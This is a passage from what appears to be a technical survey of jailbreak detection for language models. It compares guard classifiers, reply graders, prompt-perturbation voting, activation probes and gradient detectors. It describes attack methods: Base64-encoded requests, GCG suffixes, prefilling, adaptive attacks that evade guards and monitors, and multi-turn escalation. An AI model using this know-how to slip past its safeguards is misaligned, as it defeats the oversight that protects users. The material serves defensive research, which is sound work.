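| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |
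| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |

Qwen3Guard-8B's drop remains, since it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the mix. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Young singles it out as the guard that generalises best because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, but its accuracy was already low on the public prompts, which left less room for a drop.

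The real drops may have occurred because developers trained the guards on some of the public prompts, or because the guards learned the style of public jailbreaks. Young notes that the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and its author chose framings that seemed likely to work.

The labels are also open to doubt, because many of the new prompts are dual-use questions, which a person could ask for good or bad reasons. One asks how ransomware encrypts files, for a thesis. Another asks how lockpicking works, for a locksmith's apprenticeship, and a third asks which household chemicals one should never mix. The last two are among ten "boundary cases", nearly all of which the study counted as prompts to refuse. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts, but the labels may not suit every service. Most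 chatbots, for example, should answer the question about chemicals. Some of the recorded misses are therefore probably correct decisions, and 33.8% probably understates the guard's accuracy under an ordinary policy.

Other prompts are difficult under any policy. In one, a self-described penetration-testing team, which companies hire to attack their own systems, asks how to get around multi-factor authentication. A thief could send the same words. Across the prompts with a corporate framing, the guards were wrong 96.8% of the time. The text doesn't show who is asking or what they will do with the answer, so reading it better would not solve this problem. A service could use account details, ask a follow-up question, or give a general answer that leaves out the operational steps.

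Qwen3Guard-8B also misjudged 8.8% of the harmless prompts, most of which came from ordinary conversations. At that rate, it would raise about 88,000 false alarms on a service that received a million requests, 100 of them attacks.

### False alarms on unfamiliar data

A guard may also flag far more harmless prompts on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER, each on a different dataset, and tested each version on all three datasets.

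| Training data | AEGIS2.0: false positives / misses | WildGuardMix: false positives / misses | ToxicChat: false positives / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 13.5% / 14.0% | 12.3% / 15.5% | 3.0% / 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 38.5% / 7.8% | 6.2% / 13.7% | 5.2% / 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | 12.6% / 26.1% | 6.7% / 36.3% | 2.3% / 9.7% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix had a false positive rate of 6.2% on that dataset's test prompts and 38.5% on AEGIS2.0. The same model flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a good result on one hard collection does not guarantee a good result on another. Part of the increase may come from the labels, if the datasets' creators disagreed about what counts as unsafe. Even then, an operator whose own policy resembled AEGIS2.0's would still have to deal with the false positives.

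The paper's main results use F1 scores, which don't show this problem. The WildGuardMix version had a higher F1 score on AEGIS2.0 (81.9%) than on ToxicChat (68.0%), although its false positive rate was seven times higher on AEGIS2.0. This is again because the datasets have different shares of unsafe prompts. The published rates imply that just over half of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts were unsafe, compared with about 7% in ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages. With so few unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, 44% of the guard's flags were wrong even at a false positive rate of 5.2%.

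### Attacks that evolve

Most tests use a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can adapt when they are blocked. Qi and colleagues built a program that keeps a pool of methods for disguising a request and expands it by collecting new methods and recombining existing ones. After a failed attempt, the program uses the guard's verdict to choose what to try next. An attempt counted as a success if the guard passed a disguised prompt that kept its harmful purpose, whether or not a language model would then have answered it.

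Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of HarmBench's requests in their original form. With up to 60 attempts per request, the program got 99.7% of them past Qwen3Guard, after an average of 2.7 attempts. It got 99.2% past YuFeng-XGuard, another recent guard, after an average of 3.7. An older automated attack with the same limit got 58.7% past Qwen3Guard and 44.2% past YuFeng-XGuard, so the number of attempts explains only part of the result.

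The test favours the attacker in one respect, because the program receives the guard's verdict after every attempt. A service could suspend accounts after repeated flags, but attacks take fewer than four attempts on average, so many would succeed before a cautious operator acted.

Qi and colleagues then used the program to train a new guard, starting from Qwen3Guard. In each of 20 rounds, the program attacked the guard, and the researchers trained the guard on the results. Each round included nine times as many harmless examples as harmful ones. The program disguised examples of both kinds so that the guard would not learn to treat every disguise as harmful. A separate language model removed any rewritten prompt that no longer matched its original purpose.

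The resulting guard, DARWIN-Guard, flagged an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, up from 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. Its false positive rate was 2.4% on XSTest and 20.0% on the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, compared with 6.0% and 41.0% for YuFeng-XGuard. Without the disguised harmless examples in training, its false positive rate on JailbreakBench rose to 41.0%, and without any harmless training examples it reached 75.0%. The guard also passed nearly all the prompts in six sets of school-style and common-sense questions, a much easier test.

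The researchers tested the guard on types of attack they had held out of its training, to see whether it had learned more than the attacks it was trained on. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version and 26% against the final one, so continued training clearly helped.

### Meaning outside the message

The encoded request is hard to classify by embedding similarity. Unless the embedding model has learned to decode Base64, it will probably place the string near other encoded strings, whatever they contain. The contrastive score then depends on whether the operator stored encoded examples, and in which list.

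A guard model may be able to decode a short string, but the model it protects is often larger and may decode text that the guard cannot. Software that decodes the text first removes this difference for standard encodings, but not for a code that the user invents and explains earlier in the conversation. An activation probe avoids the problem in principle because it reads the protected model's own activations as that model processes the string.

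In the fraud conversation, a guard that reads one message at a time should pass the first three questions. The fourth, a request for an outline of a typical example, is dual-use. The fifth should be easy to catch if the user spells out what they want. JailbreakBench includes a plain request for a phishing email, and Young's guards had error rates of 8.9% to 27.8% on the benchmark's harmful requests, depending on the category.

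A user may write only "now turn that into a finished message", which is harmless on its own but takes its meaning from an outline in the previous turn. DARWIN-Guard is instructed to assess only the user's last query, and its input template has room for only one query.

Giving the guard the whole conversation would supply the missing context but take longer. Liu and colleagues found that one of the router's small classifiers took 0.12 seconds to process 512 tokens on a CPU and 9.7 seconds to process 8,192. On a GPU, the longer text took about a quarter of a second. An exchange classifier would also receive the reply, which contains the full scam message.

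## Signals from refusals in the reply

A finished reply shows whether the model refused, which is useful in three ways. Researchers label an attack as failed if the model refused. A service can test a prompt by altering it or running it again and checking whether the model then refuses. A refusal can also be evidence about the user, if they soon send the same request in different words.

### Matching refusal phrases

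The simplest way to label a reply is to search it for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) use a typical rule that counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The rule takes very little compute, so they could apply it to about 215,000 replies from 82 models.

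A model can decline without using a stock phrase. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, describe a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children, and a phrase matcher counted the warning as a successful jailbreak. *REFLECTOR* (2026), which proposes a defence against disguised requests, lists "I think it's illegal to do so" and a row of hash signs as refusals that matchers miss. Setting a minimum reply length catches a short row of hash signs but not the sentence.

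The opposite error is counting a compliant reply as a refusal, which happens when a model apologises and then complies. Longer phrase lists make this error more likely. The list in *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) includes "never", "is not", "harmful" and "Hello!", any of which could appear in a complete set of instructions. A normal answer to the question about killing a frozen process might say that closing the program "is not harmful", which matches two entries. Some matchers check only the start of the reply, which avoids accidental matches later on, but they still treat an opening apology as a refusal.

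In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) tested a refusal-phrase matcher on replies to 161 harmful prompts whose outcomes they had checked by hand. Their published rates imply that it recognised 61 of 65 successful attacks on Gemma 2 but only 9 of 74 on Llama 2, probably because many of Llama 2's compliant replies contained listed refusal phrases.

Phrase matching is still in use, for example in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), and may be good enough for ranking models. Helm and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge 38,947 replies, and the two methods ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.87). They differed much more on the size of an effect. One defence, which puts an example of a refused attack before the user's prompt, lowered the attack success rate by 27.6 percentage points according to the phrase matcher and by 15.0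 according to GPT-4o-mini. The matcher gave higher success rates without the defence, so they had further to fall. The example may also have taught the models to refuse in stock phrases.

### Graders that read the reply

A model-based grader reads the whole reply and judges whether it answers the harmful request. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this through a series of calls to GPT-4o-mini. The first call splits the reply into short pieces, and the next picks out those that bear on the original question. Two more calls score the selection for relevance and brevity and suggest changes, and the process repeats until the combined score stops improving. A final call checks whether the selected text fully answers the question.

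Huang and colleagues tested this grader on 330 replies to eight kinds of attack, after removing every reply that contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". Human annotators judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. A matcher that looked only for these phrases would have counted all 330 as successful and been right 22% of the time.

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Successes found |
|---|---|---|---|
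| JailMeter | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| JailMeter, distilled into a 7B model | 95.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| HarmBench, fine-tuned classifier | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% |
| HarmBench, prompted GPT-4o-mini | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| Phrase filter followed by Llama Guard | 77.9% | none flagged | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the replies were failed jailbreaks. The combination of a phrase filter and Llama Guard never classified any reply as a successful jailbreak, yet its accuracy was only three points below that of StrongREJECT, a grader that scores how specific and convincing a reply is.

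The graders also define success differently. The annotators required a complete answer, as JailMeter does, while JailbreakRadar accepts a partial answer if it is relevant and adds something new. Some of JailbreakRadar's apparent errors may therefore be partial answers that it counted as successes. A service might want to block those answers too, especially if the request concerned weapons.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) later tested graders on the same replies and found a different ranking. It ran the prompted graders on one shared model, a version of Qwen without safety restrictions. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate at 95.2%. StrongREJECT's accuracy rose to 93.0%, placing it second, and JailMeter was less accurate than both.

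The underlying model explains much of the difference, and a stronger model is not always better. Huang and colleagues found that JailMeter's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.2% when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o. With the small Qwen-2.5-7B, JailMeter found only 6.9% of successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT found none when run on GPT-5.1, perhaps because a more capable model applied the grader's strict criteria more rigorously. A grader's published accuracy therefore applies only to the model its developers tested it with.

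Davis and colleagues measured the success rate of one attack, an improved version of GCG, using the same grading prompt with three different small models as judges. The measured rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of model judges also depended heavily on the attack and target model that produced the replies.

To reduce this variation, Davis and colleagues give a model only the reply and have it write the request that the content would answer, leaving out anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. Another model call generates five decoys, which are similar requests for something slightly different. The judge compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of these comparisons.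 This method cut the range between judges from 82 percentage points to 12.

The method tends to undercount successes, because an incomplete answer may not reveal what the user asked. Suppose the request cannot be inferred from up to 20% of successful replies but can be inferred from up to 5% of failed ones. If the reconstruction is correct for 40% of replies, the true success rate is between 37% ((0.40 − 0.05) / 0.95) and 50% (0.40 / 0.80).

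Like the GPT-4o judge in Qi and colleagues' experiments, these graders receive the attacker's original question. A live service would have to infer the question, which it could do from the reply. Davis and colleagues describe an earlier defence, backtranslation, that infers the question this way and then checks whether the protected model would refuse it. This could work well on the encoded request. If the model decodes the Base64 and answers in plain English, the inferred question will also be in plain English, and the model's safety training is more likely to make it refuse. If the model answers in Base64, the service must decode the reply first.

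In the fraud conversation, the grader needs the earlier turns or an inferred request. Given only the last message as the question, it might grade the reply as a good answer to a harmless request.

### Altering the prompt and voting

Some jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so a small change may restore the refusal. SmoothLLM, a 2023 method, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote over the replies. If the model refuses most copies, the service treats the original prompt as an attack.

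A majority vote amplifies the model's tendency to refuse or comply with the altered copies. If the model refuses each copy with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it will refuse at least three of five copies 84% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, it will do so only 16% of the time, so the vote catches the prompt less often than a single altered copy would. The method therefore works better against machine-made suffixes that stop working when a few characters change. A fluent role-play prompt keeps its meaning after a few misspellings, so the model will probably comply with most of the copies.

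In the encoded request, each Base64 character carries six bits, so replacing one damages one or two characters of the hidden text, while inserting one shifts everything after it and usually makes the rest unreadable. The model might then output a message that it cannot decode the string, which a phrase matcher could count as a refusal even when the encoded text was harmless.

Sleem and colleagues compared several methods for recognising successful attacks. The table gives F1 scores on the original harmful prompts and on versions with 25% of their content swapped around.

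| Method | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, swapped | Gemma 2, original | Gemma 2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.165 | 0.462 | 0.836 | 0.571 |
| JailGuard | 0.145 | 0.316 | 0.575 | 0.395 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.171 | 0.133 | 0.985 | 0.515 |
| NegBLEURT Forest | 0.899 | 0.682 | 0.890 | 0.881 |

SmoothLLM detected 64 of the 65 successful attacks on Gemma 2 but only 7 of the 74 on Llama 2. Phrase matching also did badly on Llama 2, and a vote over refusals can't be reliable unless each refusal is recognised reliably. Sleem and colleagues ran the older methods themselves and note that JailGuard, which also alters prompts, is hard to reproduce because its thresholds are unclear, so some of its low scores may be due to the settings they chose.

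### NegBLEURT Forest

Sleem and colleagues first tested whether successful attacks produce inconsistent replies. They altered each prompt, collected ten replies and measured how similar each reply was to the other nine. For replies R₁ to Rₙ and a similarity measure S, their consistency score is

μ = maxᵢ [ (1/(n − 1)) × Σ S(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) ], with the sum over all j ≠ i.

Cosine similarity barely separated successful attacks from failed ones, since the embeddings of "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that" may be close together. NegBLEURT, a negation-sensitive model that scores how similar two sentences are, separated the successful and failed attacks better. The two groups overlapped more when the researchers altered around a fifth of the prompt or more, because the model being attacked began to misunderstand the request.

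But a jailbreak that works every time also produces consistent replies, so a consistency test may confuse it with one that always fails. NegBLEURT Forest avoids this by comparing a single reply with known refusals:

1. The researchers collect about 50 refusals, each 15 to 20 words long.
2. The protected model answers the prompt.
3. A classifier labels each sentence of the answer as a refusal, an apology or information. The program keeps the strongest refusal or apology, or the first sentence if there is none, and shortens it if necessary.
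4. An embedding model turns this sentence into 768 numbers, and the program computes its cosine similarity to the centre of the stored refusals.
5. NegBLEURT compares the sentence with each stored refusal.
6. The program repeats the results of steps 4 and 5 until each fills 768 places, then joins them to the embedding. This makes 2,304 numbers and stops the embedding from dominating.
7. An isolation forest, a method for finding outliers, repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual items tend to end up alone after fewer splits. The program tells the forest to expect one outlier, and if that is the new sentence, it reports a successful jailbreak.

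Sleem and colleagues say this removes the need for a threshold, but the instruction to expect one outlier serves the same purpose. Removing the NegBLEURT comparison lowered F1 on the combined original and altered prompts from 0.869 to 0.762 on Llama 2 and from 0.868 to 0.767 on Gemma 2. The other parts had less consistent effects. Removing step 3 lowered F1 to 0.726 on Llama 2 but raised it slightly, to 0.883, on Gemma 2.

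Step 3 can also fail when a reply apologises and then gives the forbidden instructions, because the program will keep the apology and may classify the whole reply as a refusal. NegBLEURT Forest found every successful attack on the original prompts, which suggests that the test contained few such replies.

A more serious limit is that every prompt in the test was harmful. A recipe, a translation or a normal answer to the process question does not resemble a refusal, so NegBLEURT Forest would probably report any of them as a jailbreak. It can grade attacks in an experiment, but a live service would first need another detector to decide which prompts are harmful.

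### Running the same prompt again

A service can also send the same prompt several times and get different replies, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* collected one to five replies per prompt from four small models and counted a prompt as a successful jailbreak if any reply was harmful. The measured success rate rose with the number of replies, and most of the increase came by about the third.

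The study recommends three replies as a practical compromise, but the right number depends on how often the attack works. If an attack succeeds on 20% of independent tries, at least one of three replies will be harmful 49% of the time. If it succeeds on 1%, that figure drops to 3%. More replies also produce more false alarms. If one flagged reply out of three is enough to flag a prompt, a grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would flag about 14% of harmless prompts, again assuming independence.

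The study also tested two detectors on the replies. One was a simplified version of NegBLEURT Forest that looked for inconsistency between replies. It found more harmful cases than the other detector but raised many false alarms, because a model can answer a harmless question in several ways.

The other, a TF-IDF classifier, had an AUROC of 0.702 on distilgpt2, a small model without safety training. On Gemma its AUROC was 0.670, but only about 2% of the cases were harmful, and the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.051, compared with about 0.02 for random guessing.

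The classifier's word weights help explain the poor results. None of the 50 features that counted most strongly towards "jailbreak" named a harm, and 32% were typical of instructions, such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". The classifier had learned what instructions look like, so it flagged a refusal that went on to say "here are some resources" and could miss harmful replies written as a story or description. Only 3 of the 16 successful jailbreaks on distilgpt2, and 1 of the 4 on Gemma, contained any of four common instructional phrases.

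The training labels may have contributed to this. The researchers labelled the replies with simple rules, one of which looked for "harmful or instruction-like" behaviour, so the classifier may have partly reproduced that rule. The exact scores are also uncertain because there were so few successful jailbreaks. Still, the word weights are a good reason to distrust a reply detector tested only against refusals, because it may not distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, such as a cake recipe.

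### When a refused request comes back

A user who rewords a request after a refusal may be trying to get around it. Automated attacks do this by design. Davis and colleagues describe one, PAIR, in which a second language model revises the prompt over several rounds based on the target model's replies.

A service could detect a user retrying a refused request by storing an embedding of the request and comparing the user's next few messages with it. A message that is very similar in meaning but has new wording or a new story around the request would raise the jailbreak score. A phrase matcher could identify refusals with little compute, but it would miss any that lack a stock phrase.

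Harmless users reword requests too, especially after a mistaken refusal. If a model refused the question about killing a process because of the word "kill", the user would naturally ask how to close the program instead. The signal is useful only if attackers reword more often than these users do. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 refused requests are attacks, and that 60% of the attackers and 20% of the other users reword their requests. The service would see 60 reworded attacks and 180 reworded harmless requests. Attacks would make up 25% of the reworded requests, compared with 10% of all refused requests, which might justify a closer check but not an automatic block.

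The experiments above label individual replies or prompts, so they don't show the real rates or how often attackers would avoid the check by opening a new account.

In the fraud conversation, this signal appears only if the model refuses in at least one of the five turns. If it declines to write the scam message and the user asks for the same text under another description, the service can compare the new request with the refused one.

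### Extra generations and waiting

If the service tests five altered copies of a request, it generates six replies instead of one. If each reply has 300 tokens, the copies add 1,500 tokens. Stopping each copy's reply after 30 tokens would reduce this to 150, but the check would then miss refusals that come later. The service can run the copies in parallel to save time, but this doesn't reduce computation. In a cascade that tests only 1% of requests this way, five full copies add about 5% to the total number of replies.

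NegBLEURT Forest needs only one reply, but Sleem and colleagues acknowledge that analysing it takes considerable time and GPU capacity. JailMeter made an average of 10.1 model calls and took 54 seconds per reply, while its distilled version made one call and took 19 seconds. Both versions are too slow for an ordinary chat. A grader that gives only a short verdict should be much faster, and Helm and colleagues limited their grader's output to five tokens.

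Even a fast grader can block a finished reply only if the service has not already streamed it to the user. If a full reply takes eight seconds to generate, checking it before release makes the user wait those eight seconds plus the time for the check. The service could instead check and release the reply in sections, but a harmless opening may reach the user before the harmful part appears.

Tests that alter or repeat the prompt have the same problem unless they finish before the user starts receiving the reply. Checking whether a user has reworded a refused request avoids this problem, because the evidence arrives with the user's next message, before the model begins to answer it.

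## Refusal and harm signals inside the model

If a jailbreak stops a model from refusing, the reply contains no refusal to detect, but the model's activations may still show that the request was harmful.

### Probes and the refusal direction

Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096 activations per token at each of its 32 layers. A 50-token prompt therefore produces about 6.5 million numbers, which a detector has to reduce to one score.

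A linear probe does this with a weighted sum. If h is the list of activations at one layer and token, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b. The output p estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. The model already computes h to answer the prompt, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications.

The refusal direction is a direction in activation space along which refused and answered prompts differ. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, find it with a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and, for each layer and token position, subtract the average harmless activations from the average harmful ones. Each difference is a candidate. They choose the one that most reduces refusals when they remove it from the activations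 and most increases them when they add it. The score of a new prompt is its projection onto the chosen direction r,

proj(h) = (h · r) / |r|.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (2, 5) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference r is then (0, 4), and a prompt with activations (3, 4) has a projection onto r of 16 / 4 = 4. The harmful average projects to 5 and the harmless average to 1, so this prompt is closer to the harmful group.

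A probe can be accurate just because the harmful prompts in its training data differ from the harmless ones in length or style. Adding and removing a direction in the model's activations is a stronger test, since it shows whether that direction affects refusal.

### AlignTree

AlignTree's first signal is the projection of the last token's activations at every layer. Because a straight line may not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, Goren and colleagues add a second signal from support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that can learn curved boundaries. They train one SVM for each layer at each of eight token positions, the first three and the last five, and keep the most accurate. For a 32-layer model, they train 256 and keep 16. A random forest, which averages the votes of 50 small decision trees, then turns the 32 projections and 16 SVM outputs into one score.

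The tests covered four kinds of attack. The random forest had trained on other examples of two of them, PAIR and AutoDAN, so the other two, MalwareGen and PromptInject, are better evidence about new attacks. MalwareGen consists of requests for malicious code, and PromptInject consists of instructions to ignore the model's earlier instructions. The table gives attack success rates, including rates for versions of the detector with only one signal.

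| Model | Attack | No defence | Refusal direction only | SVMs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MalwareGen | 91% | 89% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | PromptInject | 50% | 52% | 46% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MalwareGen | 9% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PromptInject | 43% | 44% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MalwareGen | 24% | 21% | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | PromptInject | 50% | 54% | 37% | 40% |

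The refusal direction did little by itself. Adding it to the SVMs helped a lot against MalwareGen on Qwen and Gemma, but elsewhere the combination was within five points of the SVMs alone. PromptInject was hard to stop on two of the three models, possibly because an instruction to ignore earlier instructions doesn't have to ask for anything harmful.

AlignTree did not increase refusals on four sets of common-sense and science questions. But those questions are easy, and the harder harmless prompts in XSTest were part of the training data. AlignTree needs no second model or extra replies. On Llama, 100 common-sense questions took about 22 seconds with AlignTree and about 407 seconds with SmoothLLM. But an operator has to train a new AlignTree for each protected model.

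### Does a jailbreak leave a trace?

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, argue that a jailbreak suppresses the signs of refusal at the end of the prompt but leaves them intact at earlier tokens. They copied activations from runs on harmful prompts, such as a question about making a bomb, into runs on similar harmless ones, such as a question about making a cake. If the model then refused the harmless question, the copied activations were enough to cause a refusal.

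Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, just after the harmful word. In a larger test on Llama 3.2 3B, copying from the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in over 60% of cases at the best layer, compared with about 30% when copying from the last token.

A language model computes each token's activations only from that token and those before it, so a suffix cannot change the activations of the request before it. This is another reason to look at earlier tokens.

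Hu and colleagues built a detector, SALO, on this idea. It reads the model's activations for every token of the prompt at about eleven middle layers. Small filters, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, scan these activations for learned patterns. SALO keeps each filter's strongest response from anywhere in the prompt, and a linear classifier combines these into a score. The detector has fewer than 20 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 prompts, from which they had removed known jailbreaks.

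The researchers compared SALO with a linear probe and GradSafe, a gradient-based detector. They set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant reply.

| Model | Attack | Attack success, no defence | Caught by linear probe | Caught by GradSafe | Caught by SALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prefilling | 75.2% | 96.5% | 0% | 99.4% |
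| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 28.8% | 82.9% | 17.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN | 44.4% | 99.2% | 10.0% | 98.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Prefilling | 85.0% | 68.1% | 1.7% | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GCG | 55.4% | 71.0% | 36.7% | 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B | AutoDAN | 96.8% | 32.0% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prefilling | 60.2% | 87.3% | 12.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 11.7% | 64.2% | 76.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDAN | 45.6% | 98.8% | 76.0% | 100% |

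SALO's advantage over a plain probe is large on Mistral but small or absent on Qwen. The paper's text claims a lead of up to 75% on GCG, but its table shows at most 25.5 percentage points.

These detection rates include attacks that the model would have refused. Testing the claim about a hidden trace requires the detection rate among successful jailbreaks, and the published figures are enough to calculate a minimum for it. On Mistral, 96.8% of AutoDAN prompts succeeded and SALO missed only 1.2% of all AutoDAN prompts, so it caught at least nearly 99% of the successful ones, which is strong evidence of a trace. The result for GCG on Llama is inconclusive because only 11.7% of prompts succeeded and SALO missed 14.6% of all prompts, so it could have missed every successful attack.

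A suffix can still weaken the signal. On Llama, SALO caught 98.3% of the plain requests but 85.4% of the GCG prompts. The suffix leaves the earlier activations unchanged but adds new ones, some of which may lead SALO's classifier to label the prompt harmless.

Detection also depends on which token's activations are read. When Hu and colleagues projected only the last token onto a refusal direction, they detected 50.4% of plain requests on Qwen but 0% of GCG attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar effect with MTK, the detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known examples. On Llama 3, MTK caught 96.9% of 850 harmful requests in a jailbreak template, but only 0.7% of the same requests with a machine-found suffix.

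The evidence for a "trajectory" across layers and tokens is weaker than the evidence for a trace. A version of SALO that examined one layer and token at a time caught 98% to 99% of plain requests, prefilling attacks and AutoDAN prompts on Llama, and 80.0% of GCG prompts. Keeping the strongest response mattered much more than examining layers and tokens together. Averaging the responses instead reduced AutoDAN detection from 100% to zero.

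The trace may also reflect harmful content or the style of a jailbreak more than a suppressed refusal. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, arranged activations in a three-dimensional array of prompts, tokens and activation values, broke the array down into a few recurring patterns, and classified each prompt by how strongly it matched them. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts formed separate groups in several models, including base models without safety training. A suppressed refusal is unlikely to explain the separation in those models because they had not been trained to refuse. A service can use the trace in either case, but how easily an attacker could remove it depends on what it reflects.

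### Adaptive attacks and encoded requests

Hu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about SALO. They modified GCG to search for suffixes that both produced a harmful answer and lowered SALO's score. On Qwen, 11 of 70 prompts evaded SALO, compared with 1 under ordinary GCG. But the number of harmful answers fell from 18 to 5, and only 1 of those 5 came from a prompt that evaded SALO. That request was for a review of a product the writer had never used, which is a doubtful example of harm.

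The test is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot remove the signal without destroying the meaning of the request. It used one model, 50 search steps and a single setting that strongly favoured evasion over success. A longer search with a better balance might achieve both, and an attacker could rewrite the request itself instead of only adding a suffix. Tehabsim and colleagues, who did not test adaptive attacks, cite earlier work in which attackers evaded monitors of this kind by optimising against them.

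The paper gives no detection rates for encoded requests. It warns that a Base64 request may not produce the signal if the model fails to decode it, and recommends decoding the text first. A model that never decodes the request is also unlikely to give an answer that helps an attacker. A model that decodes the string as part of its reply is more dangerous. A probe that checks only the prompt could miss the request, so the probe would also need to read activations while the model generates its answer.

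### Gradients

A gradient shows how a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect its error on a given text. Developers use gradients for training, and GradSafe uses them to classify prompts. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of parameters. GradSafe stores the average gradient g of some known harmful prompts and scores a new prompt x by cosine similarity,

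S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g),

where L is the loss and the gradient covers only the selected parameters.

In the SALO comparison, GradSafe caught at most 12% of prefilling attacks on any model. Hu and colleagues explain that these attacks already make an agreeable reply likely, which weakens the gradient GradSafe relies on.

GradSafe doesn't generate any text, but computing gradients takes a lot of memory. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GradSafe took 3.2 seconds per prompt and used about 51 gigabytes of extra GPU memory on Llama 3 8B. Gradient Cuff, a detector based on the size of a gradient, took almost 40 seconds per prompt.

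### Gradients in a conversation

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe on 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks. They scored every run of one or more consecutive user turns and took the highest score for the conversation. They also tried joining all the user's turns into one text.

The results depended heavily on the choice of harmless conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three-turn version had an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 synthetic chats about topics such as cooking and travel, but 0.76 against 2,000 real chats from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

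Some of these flags were probably reasonable, because the researchers left real chats containing jailbreak text in the harmless set. Length also contributed, because every extra turn is another chance to cross the threshold. The synthetic chats were mostly two turns long, while the researchers had matched the real ones in length to the attacks, which were longer. If each turn independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a seven-turn conversation would have about a 30% chance of at least one.

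Scoring single turns worked best on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.81. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 50.8% of the attacks, compared with 32.0% for joining all the turns. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless turns dilute the signal, but that does not explain the results on Qwen2.5-7B, where joining the turns worked best, although its AUROC was only 0.59.

GradSafe failed on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the single-turn AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The three-turn AUROC was 0.31, so attacks usually scored lower than real harmless chats. Subtracting the effect of earlier turns and building the reference gradient from multi-turn attacks did not improve GradSafe's results on the human-written jailbreaks.

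The detector reads only the user's turns, but much of the harmful content in a Crescendo conversation appears in the model's replies. The same is true of the fraud conversation. GradSafe might flag the last turn if the user asks outright for a scam message, but it has little to detect if the user only asks the model to turn the outline into a finished message.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC is the chance that an attack scores higher than a harmless prompt. It covers every threshold, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues compared AUROC with detection rates when false positives were limited to 1% and 5%, using real users' prompts to set the thresholds. The table shows some of the better results, averaged over twelve families of attack. HiddenDetect is another detector that reads activations.

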